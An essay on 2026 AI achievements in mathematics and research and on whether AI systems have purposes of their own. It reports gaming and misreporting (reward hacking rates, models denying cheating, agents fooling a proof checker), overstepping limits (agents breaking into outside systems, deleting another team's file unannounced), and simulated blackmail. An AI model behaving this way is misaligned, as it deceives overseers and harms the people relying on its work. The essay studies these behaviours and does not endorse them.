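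OpenAI says its researchers and agents did not see Buckmaster and Alpöge's work before its release, but it cannot rule out that anonymised data from the pair's use of its products helped improve its models. The agents could read a stored copy of the internet, which presumably included papers by Córdoba and Martínez-Zoroa. The general idea of using a force to make a fluid break down was therefore available from human work. That idea doesn't account for the whole result, since OpenAI says its proofs differ significantly from Buckmaster and Alpöge's, and its Euler proof used no force.

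### The Riemann hypothesis

The Riemann hypothesis is about the zeta function, which begins as the sum

ζ(s) = 1 + 1/2ˢ + 1/3ˢ + 1/4ˢ + …

and which mathematicians extend to complex numbers where this sum has no finite value. In 1859 Bernhard Riemann conjectured that, apart from the zeros at −2, −4, −6 and so on, the function is zero only at points whose real part is 1/2.

The positions of these zeros determine how regularly the primes occur. There are 78,498 primes below one million, and a standard formula estimates about 78,628, which is 130 too many. If the hypothesis is true, the formula's error for any number x above about 2,700 is less than √x × ln x ÷ (8π). This limit is about 550 for one million.

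Alpöge chose the problem himself and announced a proof of the Riemann hypothesis on 20 November 2026. *Claude and Levent Alpöge Prove the Riemann Hypothesis* (Mowshowitz, 2026) gives his timeline, which runs from 6 October, when OpenAI announced a related technique, to 16 November. Alpöge wrote that he combined two quite different ideas and guided the work to the right setting, and that Claude then began to leave him in awe. *Anthropic worker claims to have solved a Holy Grail of math problems* (Golden, 2026) quotes him as saying that Claude "far outpaced me near the finish line".

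His main example shows how the proof combines old and new ideas. The proof derives from an argument by Stepanov that established a simpler version of the Riemann hypothesis, for objects called function fields. To count the solutions of an equation, Stepanov's method constructs a polynomial with a repeated zero at every solution. A polynomial of degree d has at most d zeros, counting repeats, so if each solution counts m times, there are at most d/m solutions. Finding repeated zeros involves differentiation, which works for polynomials but has no obvious equivalent for whole numbers.

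Alpöge and Claude replaced the repetitions with a chain of operations called theta lifts. For a sum over prime powers up to X, Claude suggested a chain of √X steps, which Alpöge expected would astonish other mathematicians.

Alpöge published the proof as 17 million lines of Lean instead of a conventional paper. The Lean and Mathlib communities' *Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026) certified it the next day. Dozens of people had compiled the code without errors. Two independent tools confirmed that the theorem it proved exactly matched the statement of the hypothesis that experts had already vetted in Mathlib, Lean's shared mathematics library. Several checkers, including con-leche, accepted the proof.

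On 25 November, Luke Sernau and colleagues at Anthropic used Claude to produce a version of about 76,000 lines, more than 200 times shorter. Michael Rubinstein reports in *Alpöge/Claude proof of the Generalized Riemann Hypothesis* (2026) that both versions passed his checks.

Alpöge is an expert, and his guidance evidently mattered. An earlier experiment used much less guidance. Jarred Sumner, an Anthropic employee who is not a mathematician, asked a research version of Claude to "take a real stab" at the Riemann hypothesis and left the mathematical choices to the model. It tried 650 ideas, and none worked. Sumner told it to try again, and it spent a day and a half coordinating about 60 other copies of Claude, which ran thousands of numerical checks and reviewed each other's work. Sumner mostly contributed encouragement such as "keep going". Claude didn't prove the hypothesis, but it found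 a new lower bound concerning the zeros of the zeta function.

### Other results of 2026

Language models have had other successes in mathematics. Williams (2026) writes in *An Anthropic mathematician just solved math’s most famous problem* that a language model first solved a fairly well-known problem in May, when OpenAI announced a result on Erdős's unit distance conjecture. In October OpenAI released 706 significant results at once. On the day of the Riemann announcement, Alpöge and Buckmaster also announced a stronger result on Navier–Stokes.

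In October, OpenAI's models proved the local smoothing conjecture, a 1991 problem about how sharply waves can focus. In November, they disproved the polynomial Hirsch conjecture, which concerns shapes with flat faces in many dimensions. A path of at most three edges joins any two corners of a cube, and the conjecture was that a fairly short path always exists in higher dimensions too.

A list of successes can mislead if people mostly hear about the problems that happened to suit AI. Mowshowitz quotes Eliezer Yudkowsky, a prominent writer on the dangers of AI, who thinks this doubt was reasonable for earlier results but not for the Riemann hypothesis, because people had so often named that problem in advance as a test.

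### Old ideas in new proofs

Guillen accepts that a model's output can contain a new and insightful mathematical idea. Following Farrell and colleagues, he treats models as a cultural technology, so he thinks such an idea should be "a source of communal pride" for mathematicians. In his view, the proofs draw on a tradition that mathematicians built over centuries and training compressed into a model's weights. Buckmaster credited Córdoba and Martínez-Zoroa, which Guillen sees as support for this view.

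The Riemann proof also relied on earlier human work. It adapts Stepanov's argument, and Rubinstein has compiled a list of the published results that the Lean version uses. Claude would probably not have found the proof without that work.

But human proofs also depend on earlier work. Buckmaster and Alpöge started from the ideas of Córdoba and Martínez-Zoroa, and nobody would say that Buckmaster was merely passing on other people's mathematics. In the broadest sense, every proof recombines old material. Rubinstein found that the Riemann proof depends only on Lean's three standard axioms, so each of its millions of lines applies known rules to known starting points, as does any proof a person writes in Lean from those axioms. Recombination in this sense can't rule out originality without ruling it out for every mathematician.

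It is more useful to ask how hard it was to find the right combination. The ideas were available, and many number theorists knew Stepanov's argument, which had been in print for decades. But experts did not expect anyone to combine them soon. Williams reports that Terence Tao, one of the world's leading mathematicians, had recently speculated that an AI-assisted proof of the Riemann hypothesis might come in 2050.

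Guillen could be right about where the ideas came from, and the systems could still deserve much of the credit, because proving a theorem also requires finding the steps. To show that the new proofs came mostly from earlier mathematics, historians of mathematics would have to trace their main steps to particular sources and see how much was left over. Nobody can do this well until people understand the proofs.

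### Answers without understanding

In *After Math*, the philosophers De Toffoli and Duede (2026) deny that AI really solved the Navier–Stokes problem. They distinguish a logical proof, which a mechanical procedure can check, from an intelligible proof, which gives mathematicians ideas they can grasp, explain to each other and use elsewhere. People used to need some of those ideas to construct a very complicated logical proof, so the two kinds of proof usually came together. AI can now produce a logical proof without an intelligible one, and they call the result an answer rather than a solution.

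The early response to the Riemann proof fits this description. The mathematician Alex Kontorovich, whom Golden quotes, thinks a proof the computer accepts will very probably satisfy him too, but says he doesn't yet understand this one. Rubinstein has used AI tools to write a 265-page guide in ordinary mathematical language, but it relies on thirteen hypotheses that it doesn't prove.

De Toffoli and Duede's distinction between an answer and a solution is useful, but it is a poor test of what a system can do. If mathematicians fully understand OpenAI's proof by next summer, the answer will have become a solution, even though neither the proof nor the system that found it will have changed. De Toffoli and Duede also wrote only four days after the announcement, when few people could have studied the accompanying manuscript.

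In *The technical debt of AI-generated mathematics*, Henry Cohn (2026) also distinguishes answers from understanding. He thinks current models are much better at solving problems than at explaining the solutions. Their proofs are often messy and full of unnecessary calculations, but may contain "genuinely novel and important ideas". Mathematicians then have to do the unpleasant work of extracting those ideas, and they get little credit for it.

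Cohn points out that human work often goes through a messy stage too, and that people also write proofs others can't follow. His example is Shinichi Mochizuki's claimed proof of the ABC conjecture, which has had little impact because the wider community hasn't been able to fully understand it. Cohn says that even if the proof is valid, an impenetrable solution is barely progress. He is criticizing the proof as a contribution to mathematics, and it would be odd to conclude from this that Mochizuki had only been matching patterns.

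The lack of explanation might count against the models in one respect. A person who has found a proof can usually say which idea made it work and where else that idea might apply. If a model could not do this even when asked, its ability would be narrower than a mathematician's. The shorter version of the Riemann proof suggests that Claude can at least help remove unnecessary material, but even a short proof can lack an explanation.

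### Four meanings of "new"

Whether models can produce something new depends on whether "new" means a new answer, method, concept or question. For example, the Riemann hypothesis was a new question in 1859, but Riemann could ask it only because earlier mathematicians had introduced the concept of a complex number. Stepanov later found a new method for a simpler version, and the 2026 proof gave the answer.

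AI systems have produced new answers. Nobody knew whether the Navier–Stokes equations could break down under a smooth force until September 2026, when AI agents produced a correct proof that settled the question. They can't have retrieved the proof from stored text, because nobody had written it. Shallow rules of thumb may have helped the agents decide what to try, but they can't fully explain a proof in which every step has to be right.

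There is also good, though less conclusive, evidence of new methods. Adapting Stepanov's argument to whole numbers using a long chain of theta lifts appears to be new, and Alpöge attributes the striking choice of the chain's length to Claude. But he supplied much of the approach, so both deserve credit for the method. As far as OpenAI's account shows, its proofs involved less detailed guidance from people, but specialists will need time to establish how much of the technique is original.

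The case for new concepts is much weaker. In March 2026 Tao said that mathematicians prize problems like the Riemann hypothesis partly because they are "pretty sure a new type of mathematics has to be created" to solve them. He also mentioned another possibility, a connection between areas that nobody had connected before. Alpöge's description of the proof sounds more like a connection. Williams writes that the proof is still too long and rough to tell whether it contains ideas useful elsewhere. Any Lean proof of this size contains many new definitions, but most only help get from one step to the next. A definition becomes an important concept when mathematicians start using it for other purposes, which may take years.

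As for new questions, people had already posed all the famous problems that AI solved in 2026. Tao's remark doesn't settle whether AI can pose a good new question, since it concerns what solving an existing problem requires. The agents certainly posed smaller questions along the way, as anyone must when breaking a proof into parts. Sumner's experiment went a little further, because Claude was free to choose its own mathematics and ended up with a different result from the one he had asked for. But improving a lower bound is a familiar kind of goal, and Claude reached it while working on a problem a person had given it.

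This is weak evidence that models can't ask good questions, because their developers had little reason to want them to. A company that wants to show what its model can do will choose a well-known problem. Mathematicians can also win admiration for solving problems they didn't pose. Maryna Viazovska won the Fields Medal, one of the highest honours in mathematics, for solving a problem that Cohn had spent years on.

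A fairer test would be to have a system propose its own problems and see which ones mathematicians chose to work on. People would still have to judge which problems were worth solving, because Lean can check whether a proof is correct but not whether a question is interesting.

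## Who sets the task and decides what counts as success

People had posed all the famous problems that AI systems solved in 2026, so a critic can say that the systems were still serving other people's purposes. But setting a task involves several decisions, and AI systems already make some of them. Suppose a travel company's website has a faulty date form:

| Decision | Example | Who usually makes it now |
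|---|---|---|
| Choosing a subgoal | Look first at the code that counts the days in each month | The agent |
| Choosing a project | Repair the date form before speeding up the search page | A person, though an agent can suggest projects |
| Judging the result | Decide whether the repair is good enough | A person, or tests that people wrote or approved |
| Choosing a final aim | Sell holidays at a profit | People |

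Someone can make one of these decisions without making the others. A technician may design every experiment in a laboratory but have no say in what the laboratory studies, and few employees chose their company's aims. Evidence that AI systems choose subgoals well therefore doesn't show that they could choose a project, or that they have aims of their own.

### Purposes of one's own

One argument that AI systems serve only the purposes people give them compares them with other things people make. *An Aristotelian ontology of instrumental goals* (2025) contrasts an oak tree with a bed. Growing, feeding and reproducing are part of what it is to be an oak, whereas a bed is for sleeping on only because people make and use it for that. On this view, AI systems are like the bed, because maximising a reward, serving users and finishing tasks are ends that people impose on them.

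But a coding agent, unlike a bed, changes its approach when a repair fails. The philosopher Nicholas Shea allows for this difference in *AI systems do not (yet) have purposes of their own* (2026), which introduces his paper "Agency, AI, and acting for a purpose of the agent's own". He accepts that AI agents and living things have purposes, unlike rocks and glaciers, but argues that these purposes are of fundamentally different kinds. In his view, current AI agents act for purposes that come from outside, whereas organisms have purposes of their own, which arise in nature together with goal-directed behaviour.

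A common idea in the philosophy of biology shows how an argument for this conclusion can go:

1. Behaviour has a purpose, and not only effects, if it happens because of what it tends to bring about. A glacier carves a valley, but the valley doesn't help to explain why the glacier moves.
2. A bacterium swims towards sugar. The sugar gives it energy, which keeps it alive and able to swim. Finding sugar therefore helps to explain why the bacterium is still there, swimming.
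3. Finding sugar counts as success for the bacterium whatever anyone else wants. If it swims the wrong way for long enough, it starves.
4. A coding agent repairs the date form because a developer asked it to and because training rewarded similar repairs. If the repair fails, the weights stay the same and the company goes on paying for the electricity.
5. A passing test therefore counts as success only because people wanted the test to pass.

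These steps don't require cells or DNA, so a machine could in principle meet the same condition as the bacterium. This fits Shea's claim that the source of such purposes is not tied to organic life, and it answers the complaint that the distinction is just a prejudice in favour of living things.

*How to Count AIs* (2026), a paper on legal liability, makes the opposite claim, that AI agents "already promote goals of their own". Its evidence is that they pursue goals nobody intended. One version of ChatGPT was rewarded in training for replies that users liked, and became so eager to please that it encouraged dangerous ideas. In simulations where a model's goals conflicted, leading models sometimes attempted blackmail.

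Shea thinks a system doesn't have purposes of its own even when it starts to pursue goals its makers didn't want. The behaviour of early heat-seeking missiles makes this plausible. They sometimes locked on to the sun instead of an aircraft and kept correcting their course towards it. Nobody wanted this, but the missile had not acquired a purpose of its own. It was steering towards heat, as its makers had built it to do, and heat was an imperfect stand-in for aircraft. The flattering version of ChatGPT was similar, with users' approval as an imperfect stand-in for helping them.

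The biological argument is weaker if one considers a model's whole commercial life. Companies keep the models that customers like and withdraw others, so pleasing people helps a model stay in use, just as giving more milk helps a cow stay on a farm. But a cow also digests grass and heals its own cuts, which would keep it alive for a while if the farmer left, and a model does nothing comparable.

Shea thinks AI systems could come to have purposes of their own and sees "tiny hints" of this already. He presents this as a choice, since people could instead develop AI systems as increasingly powerful tools. On the biological account, an agent would be moving in that direction if it earned the money for its own computing, repaired its own software and kept doing whatever had helped it to survive. A body alone would probably not give it purposes of its own. *From Deceptive Outputs to Deceptive Mechanisms*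 (2026) suggests that stronger agency may require learning through contact with the physical world, but grants that such contact may not by itself create an objective that comes from within. A robotic vacuum cleaner, for example, returns to its dock when its battery runs low, but only because its makers designed it to recharge so that it could keep cleaning.

This kind of agency has little to do with intelligence. By the biological standard, a crude program that paid for its own server by sending spam might come closer to having a purpose of its own than a sophisticated system that proved theorems on request. So if the argument is right, no achievement in mathematics or programming would show that a system has its own purposes. Lacking such purposes also doesn't limit what a system can achieve or how much damage it can do.

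### Agency in the scaffold or in the system

Another argument against calling current systems full agents concerns where their agency comes from. Xing, Deng and Hou (2026), in *Critique of Agent Model*, call a system "agentic" if its competence depends on workflows engineers have built around it, and "agentive" if its abilities arise from within. They compare systems on goals, identity, decision-making, self-regulation and learning, and argue that genuine agency requires the structures for all five to be inside the system.

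The agent that fixed the leap-year bug was mostly agentic in this sense, since the scaffold passed the agent's goal, notes and limits to the model. Only the decisions about what to do next came from the model. If someone had deleted the developer's instruction halfway through, the model would have had to guess the goal from the remaining text.

*Critique of Agent Model* also proposes a design for a system that would do more of this itself. It would break large goals into smaller ones, keep an identity that changes over time, and simulate the results of its actions with a separately trained world model. It would also learn to regulate itself and direct its own learning.

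The distinction is useful to engineers, but it doesn't settle whose goals a system serves. A person with severe memory loss may depend on a notebook to know what to do each day, but the plans in it are still their own. Conversely, a company could train a model so thoroughly to maximise sales that it did so without instructions, and the goal inside the model would still have come from the company.

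A system does need some way, inside it or at least somewhere, to keep its goals from undermining each other. Shea argues in *Realist Representational Explanations of Agency Should Require Some Unity of Purpose* that this coherence is a separate dimension of agency. His example is someone at a buffet who wants both food and the respect of friends, and has to weigh the two in a fairly stable way. A coding agent that refused to edit the tests at one step and rewrote them twenty steps later, with no new information, would do badly on this dimension however clever each step was.

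### Choosing experiments

The best evidence that AI systems can choose their own subgoals comes from AI research. *TasteVal* (Jaffe and Sherburn, 2026) separated choosing an experiment from carrying it out. The model being tested, called the Researcher, described an experiment in words. A second agent, the Coder, wrote the code, ran the experiment and reported the results. The Researcher then designed the next experiment, and the cycle repeated until it had used 40 hours of computing on a single Nvidia H100 chip or five days had passed.

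Jaffe and Sherburn also recruited 24 human experts, who worked with the same Coder and the same limits. At least two experts attempted each of the eight tasks, and the better or best attempt became the baseline. The main measure is

compute multiplier = computing time the expert needed to reach a score ÷ computing time the model needed to reach it.

If the expert took 40 hours to reach a score that the model reached in 20, the multiplier is 2. Claude Opus 5.5 averaged 2.3, with a 95% confidence interval from 1.15 to 4.37, so it probably beat the best human attempts, though the size of its lead is uncertain. Each of its runs cost about $282, while an expert's cost $9,123.

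Beforehand, Jaffe and Sherburn chose the research problems, supplied the data, wrote the scoring code, set the budget and provided the Coder. They note that *TasteVal* doesn't measure whether a model can pick problems worth solving.

To test what happened without some of this help, they withheld the scoring method and the data for checking progress on four of the tasks, and told the models only that someone would compute a score. Claude Opus 5.0's multiplier fell from 1.12 to 0.54. With only four tasks, the drop is not statistically significant, and the comparison puts the model at a disadvantage because the experts had known how the scoring worked. In almost every run, the models made their own tests. Opus 5.0 often built them from public datasets that matched its guess about the hidden data. An older model, Opus 4.5, mostly reused part of its training data, and its tests often predicted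 the real score poorly. So models can devise a criterion for success when nobody gives them one, although here they were trying to guess a criterion that someone else had already set.

Models were worse than the experts at judging whether a result was meaningful. The strongest human researchers first measured how much scores varied between identical runs, then ignored any improvement smaller than that variation. Claude Fable 5.1 rarely repeated an experiment to check the result.

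Jaffe and Sherburn also had an AI model sort 540 of the final submissions by originality. None contained a component that was new to the research literature. This doesn't show that models can't invent anything, because the experts' submissions contained no new components either. Of those, 72% combined known components, 20% followed a known recipe, and 8% changed a known component.

### Choosing a project

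Models seem to be weaker at choosing what to study, but this is harder to measure. Hall and Myers (2026), in *Can AI Out-Research My PhD Advisor?*, asked 19 models to propose studies of cause and effect in American politics. Graders then compared each proposal with a condensed version of a paper by the political economist Jim Snyder, without knowing which was which. They judged GPT-4's methods better than Snyder's only 9% of the time, but they rated the methods of almost all the leading models released in 2026 above his. They still mostly thought Snyder's questions would teach them more.

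The human graders, PhD candidates in the field, did not consistently agree about which questions were better. Hall and Myers therefore wonder whether the quality of a research question in politics is a meaningful target. If experts can't agree, the result is weak evidence that models have poor judgement.

In AI safety, experienced researchers agree more often. Anthropic asked them to choose between paired research proposals and kept 92 pairs for a test called TASTE. Anthropic estimates that another researcher would agree with the test's answers 77% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing, so the field has at least a partly shared standard to compare a model's choices with.

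In *IdeaTaste*, Zhong, Xu and colleagues (2026) gave six models the research literature in four areas of computing up to the end of 2025, then compared the models' more than 90,000 research proposals with papers that people published in 2026. The proposals matched the 2026 papers only 18% as closely as those papers matched each other. They matched much more often on the problem than on the approach to solving it.

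A proposal that matched no human paper might still be better than the published work, so the researchers also asked experts to review some proposals without knowing who had written them. The proposals with no match did worst, which suggests that they were weaker ideas, not good ones that people had missed. But models trained before 2026 matched more human ideas than later models did, so the score may not track good judgement very closely. The six models also included small, cheap ones such as Claude Haiku 4.5 and Gemini 3.5 Flash-Lite, so the leading models might do better.

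In all of these studies, someone told the model to propose research and named the field. A stricter test would leave even that open.

### Models without a task

In *What Do LLM Agents Do When Left Alone?*, Szeider (2025) gave six leading models of the time no task. Their instructions read, "You have no external task and can do what you want." Each model could store memories and send messages to a human operator, who wrote only in reply. Whenever a model finished, the scaffold restarted it with its last output as the new input. Each model had three runs of ten cycles.

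In seven of the 18 runs, the model set itself a project and worked through it. In four, it designed experiments on its own thinking, and in the other seven, it wrote philosophy about its own nature. The choice depended heavily on the model. OpenAI's GPT-5 and o3 chose projects in every run, and Claude Opus 4.1 chose philosophy in every run.

One run of o3 began by looking into how ants use scent trails to find routes, which had already inspired a family of search algorithms. It proposed adding a "negative" scent to steer the simulated ants away from bad routes, worked out some of the mathematics, and wrote a program to test the idea. It couldn't run the program, so it checked the code by reasoning alone and found four bugs. In this run, the model chose the project and the subgoals and judged its own work, without anyone asking about ants or saying what a good result would be.

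It is less clear that the model had an aim of its own. The instructions also described it as an agent "designed for continuous exploration" that had to choose what to explore, which is a kind of task. The scaffold restarted it after every cycle, so its persistence isn't evidence of a drive to continue. Szeider thinks the patterns probably reflect the models' training data and design. A model trained on thousands of research papers may continue a blank page as a research project, which would fit the role-play account.

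Researchers have tried to build systems that generate their own goals since long before language models. Douglas Lenat's program AM, from 1976, started with about a hundred simple mathematical concepts and looked for interesting new ones. It arrived, without being asked about either, at prime numbers and at Goldbach's conjecture that every even number above two is the sum of two primes. In 1991 Jürgen Schmidhuber proposed making a learning system curious by rewarding it whenever its predictions improved, so that it would look for things it could learn. Such systems choose their own projects, but a person wrote the rule they use to judge what is interesting.

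### Gaming the check

Reward hacking means passing the check for a task without doing the task as intended. For example, when the test for the year 1900 failed, the agent working on the leap-year bug could easily have added a rule that applied only to 1900. All 42 tests would have passed, but the form would still have accepted 29 February 2100, even though 2100 is not a leap year. In reinforcement learning, an automatic check can't distinguish this repair from a proper one, so training makes both more likely.

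Leading models still do this, though some do it far more than others. The AI security company Gray Swan launched its *Frontier Hazard Tracker* in December 2026. The tracker reports the share of runs in which an agent cheated, averaged over 25 scenarios in 11 simulated environments, with each variant repeated five times. Google's Gemini 4 Neon cheated in 8.0% of runs. *OpenAI and Anthropic Agents Cheat Far Less Than Rivals* (Faisal, 2026) reports that the lowest rate was 0.8%, for OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra, and that Google's Gemini 3.8 Flash reached 62.8%. In one scenario, an agent had to free up space in storage that several teams shared. It deleted a large file that another team was still using and finished without telling anyone.

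These rates depend on the scenarios, so they don't predict how often a model will cheat in an ordinary office. But a difference between 0.8% and 62.8% on the same scenarios shows that agents built from language models don't inevitably cheat often.

In *Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking*, Vaid (2026) studied what leads agents to cheat by giving them programming problems in which one test was faulty. An honest agent could submit correct code that failed this test, or report the fault. The instructions forbade writing code to satisfy the faulty test, and agents working alone broke this rule 7% of the time. In teams that shared a record of everyone's work, 33% cheated in the first round, before the record contained anything to copy.

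The cause was one sentence in the teams' instructions, which said that code passing the visible tests would be accepted. When agents working alone received the same sentence, 30 of 68 cheated.

### A goal of its own or a badly specified one?

In Vaid's experiment, the instructions gave agents a rule and then described a check that would accept work that broke it. Many agents worked to pass the check rather than follow the rule. This suggests that many agents judge success by what they are told will be accepted, which supports the view that reward hacking comes from a badly specified goal.

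Clearer instructions reduce cheating but don't eliminate it. Kouremetis (2026), in *Every Model Cheats*, gave 22 models a set of cybersecurity puzzles, some of which had published solutions. The cheating rate fell from 33.0% to 8.5% when the models were told to solve the puzzles legitimately, given a list of forbidden methods and warned that cheating meant failure. Eight models still passed some puzzles by cheating under the strictest instructions, and four cheated more after a warning. The UK's AI Security Institute also found cheating in all five leading models it tested on cybersecurity tasks. Most would not admit it when asked, according to Constantin (2026) in *Every frontier AI model the UK tested for cheating cheated*.

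An agent that cheats after someone has told it exactly what not to do has learned in training to satisfy checks, so vague instructions alone don't explain its behavior. This tendency can outweigh what the user says, and it can also extend beyond the original tasks. *(Some) Natural Emergent Misalignment from Reward Hacking in Non-Production RL*, by Golechha, Black and Bloom, describes an earlier Anthropic experiment in which models that learned to cheat on programming tasks later misbehaved in unrelated tests.

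It is therefore reasonable to say that some models have a goal that nobody assigned them. That does not settle whether the goal is their own in the philosophical sense. An employee whose bonus depends on answering many calls might hang up on customers after thirty seconds. The employer has specified the goal badly, but the employee also has a further reason for gaming it, such as paying the rent. An AI agent that games a test shows no sign of a further reason. The explanation ends with the fact that training rewarded passing tests, just as the explanation of the missile ended with heat.

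Some agents judge work by the intended standard even when the automatic check fails to enforce it. tbreak reports on a Google DeepMind study in which a group of agents had to prove mathematical statements. After 37 genuine proofs, one agent found a way to fool the automatic checker and shared it, and the group "solved" the remaining 34 problems in 27 minutes. But about 24% of the agents objected. They checked the fake proofs, warned the others and proposed better verification, though they had no power to stop the cheating. These agents recognized that the checker was accepting fake proofs, and still judged the work by whether the proofs were valid. That standard probably came from human mathematics through training, so applying it doesn't show that the agents had purposes of their own. But it is evidence against the claim that AI systems can only judge success by the check someone gives them.

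### The incidents of 2026

During cybersecurity tests in 2026, AI agents entered real outside computer systems. OpenAI's agents broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, and Claude models entered outside systems in four other incidents. Many people took these events as proof that AI systems had begun to pursue their own goals.

According to Anthropic's own account of the Claude incidents, *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026), the models had been told they were in a simulation, but a set-up mistake had connected them to the internet. Anthropic judged their behaviour misaligned because they dismissed evidence that their surroundings were real and pursued their tasks recklessly. It found no attempt to hide anything. On this account, the models held too closely to the goal people had given them and did not replace it with another.

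The OpenAI agents that set up a message board to help each other cheat also started with an assigned task. The Cooperative AI Foundation's *Lessons from Recent Multi-Agent Safety Incidents* suggests that agents were unlikely to find the board unless they were already looking for ways to cheat, and that the board may have helped them justify what they were doing.

Archer and Suhendra (2026), in *The AIs Are Not Going Rogue*, go further and argue that such incidents show the limits of the systems' intelligence. When a plan keeps running into trouble, a person can step back and ask whether it still makes sense. A person who does this takes responsibility for the plan, so it is no longer just somebody else's. Archer and Suhendra think language models can't do this, and call them "plot extenders" that continue a story from the inside and can't notice that it has become absurd.

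This describes the Claude incidents well, since the models kept acting out a simulation after the evidence suggested it wasn't one. But it is much too strong as a claim about what models can never do, because the agents that objected to fake proofs did question what their group was doing. Archer and Suhendra could reply that those agents were only extending a different plot, the familiar whistleblower story. But if any sign of reflection counts as another plot, no behaviour could show that a model had reflected, and the claim could not be tested.

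### Where people's aims come from

Critics of the distinction can point out that people don't choose their aims from nothing either. They get hunger and curiosity from evolution, a language and often a religion from their parents and schools, and their daily tasks from employers. If an aim that comes from outside can't be one's own, then people have no aims of their own.

Shea could answer that what matters is whom an aim serves, not where it came from. Evolution made people hungry, but evolution has no goals, so hunger isn't a means to somebody else's end. It keeps the hungry person from starving. Employers do impose purposes, but employees usually accept them for their own reasons, such as supporting a family, and can resign when those reasons no longer apply. A current AI agent has only the imposed purpose and no interests of its own that the work serves.

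This answer works well for hunger, but it doesn't cover everything people care about. A political hunger striker's aim works against survival, yet few people would deny that it is the striker's own. To cover such cases, a defender of the distinction could say that people also make an aim their own by examining it and deciding to keep it. But an AI system might be able to do that without maintaining itself as an organism does, and then the difference between people and machines would depend on how well the system could reflect and whether its conclusions lasted.

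The answer also depends on what counts as the system. *Agency Is Frame-Dependent* (2025) argues that whether something is an agent depends on where its boundary is drawn and what counts as meaningfully pursuing a goal. A set of weights does nothing to maintain itself, but a company that sells a model's work and uses the money to buy more computers and train a better model does, and the model is part of that process. People currently run such companies and decide what they are for. If AI agents took over more of those decisions, it would be harder to say that the purposes still came from outside the system.

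## How much supervision the systems need

A system that works only on other people's goals could still need very little supervision, as a dishwasher does. Critics say that AI agents need a great deal. Mikhail Voloshin, who runs a company that builds software and AI systems for businesses, makes this complaint in *Stop treating AI agents like mind readers* (2026). He says that a language model generates likely responses from patterns in human-made material and can imitate careful reasoning without having judgement. Someone who asks for a simple calculator may get an app with a login page, a leaderboard and a request to use the camera. If the user then asks the AI to remove the extras, it may delete the subtraction function as well. Users waste time and money on corrections, and even experienced engineers can mistake repeated attempts for progress.

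Voloshin gives no figures for how often this happens. He recommends an "intern test", which means giving the AI only the information it needs for one task, defining the output and limiting its permissions. He doesn't say that someone must watch an agent constantly.

Supervision is evidence about ability only when the reason for it is that someone may not yet know how to do the job. Companies supervise interns partly for this reason, which disappears as the interns improve. But a company also wouldn't let a brilliant intern sign contracts, because someone has to answer for those contracts. Many businesses likewise require two people to approve a large payment, however careful both are.

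Voloshin's examples involve both. The calculator example shows a failure of competence. He also imagines a small jewellery maker who asks an agent to "increase visibility". The agent then promises large retailers more jewellery than the owner can make. It arguably showed poor judgement, but the owner had also given it a vague instruction and the power to make commitments.

### Why long tasks are hard

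Small errors add up over a long task, which is why a model that gets each step of a 100-step proof right 99% of the time completes the proof in only about 37% of its tries. Now suppose that an agent with the same error rate catches and repairs nine errors in ten. Only 0.1% of steps then leave an error behind, and its chance of completing 100 steps rises to

0.999¹⁰⁰ ≈ 90%.

With repairs, the agent could take 1,000 steps before its chance of success fell back to 37%. Catching errors can therefore matter as much as avoiding them, but an agent needs some sign that it has made one. The agent that fixed the leap-year bug corrected its first attempt because a test failed.

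These calculations assume that errors are independent, which they often aren't. An agent that misreads the instructions at the third step may get the next 97 wrong, and if it checks its own work, it may misread them again. Results for GPT-5, a 2025 OpenAI model, suggest that failures cluster on particular tasks. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* reports that on tasks taking a human expert between 90 minutes and three hours, GPT-5 always succeeded on about a third, always failed on about a third, and had mixed results on the rest. With an even chance on every attempt, it would have succeeded six times out of six on only one task in 64. Retrying therefore helps less than the calculations suggest, because many failures would happen again.

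### METR's time horizons

The best-known measure of how long a task AI can handle is METR's time horizon. A model's 50% time horizon is the length of task, measured by how long it takes a skilled person, that the model is predicted to complete half the time. METR pays professionals in software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity to attempt most of the tasks, and averages the times of those who succeed. It then runs each model on the same tasks and fits a curve to the results:

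chance of success = 1 ÷ (1 + (t/h)ᵇ)

Here t is the time a person needs to do the task, h is the 50% horizon, and b controls how steeply success falls as tasks get longer. When t equals h, the chance of success is one half.

By this measure, GPT-5 had a horizon of about 2 hours and 17 minutes. *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)* (Cotra, 2026) gives about five hours for Claude Opus 4.5 and about 12 hours for Opus 4.6, which Anthropic released two and a half months later. In January, Ajeya Cotra, who now works at METR, predicted a horizon of 24 hours by the end of 2026. By March she thought her forecasts for software engineering were much too conservative.

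The newer values are very uncertain. The 95% confidence interval for Opus 4.6 runs from 5.3 to 66 hours, mainly because METR had few tasks long enough to challenge it. METR has warned since May 2026 that measurements above 16 hours are unreliable with that set of tasks. In November, Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues published an update with much longer and more open-ended tasks, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (2026). Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026) reports that some abilities were still improving exponentially, but that models were weaker on tasks requiring judgement. For example, they did worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments.

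The trend is more reliable than any single value. *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend* (ErnestScribbler, 2026) reanalysed the data to allow for uncertainty about how long the tasks take people. The doubling time changed by less than 10% in every version of the analysis, but counting people's failed attempts raised the horizons by 28–47%. *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons* (Fithian, 2026) found that going from 3 minutes to 30 is much easier for AI than going from 30 minutes to five hours, although both are tenfold increases.

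A 12-hour horizon measures how hard a task is by how long it takes people, not how long they can leave an agent alone. Agents usually finish much faster than people do. METR's tasks also come with clear instructions and automatic scoring, which most jobs lack, and METR has found that agents do substantially worse when people judge the whole result.

### When half isn't good enough

An agent that succeeds half the time is useful if its work is easy to check, for example when a developer can use a good automatic test to discard the failures. When a person has to find the failures, the 80% or 99% horizon (the length of task the agent can complete at that success rate) matters more.

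The philosopher Toby Ord proposed a simple way to estimate these. Ord (2025), in *Is there a half-life for the success rates of AI agents?*, suggested that an agent has a constant chance of failing during each minute that a person would need for the task. Success then declines like a radioactive substance with a half-life of h:

chance of success = 2^(−t/h)

Setting this to 80% gives t ≈ 0.32h, so the 80% horizon is about a third of the 50% horizon.

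Ord withdrew this hypothesis in February 2026 after an analysis by Hamilton (2026). In Ord's *Hazard Rates for AI Agents Decline as a Task Goes On*, he accepts that an agent's risk of failure is highest at the start and falls later. Hamilton's model adds a number k to the formula:

chance of success = 2^(−(t/h)ᵏ)

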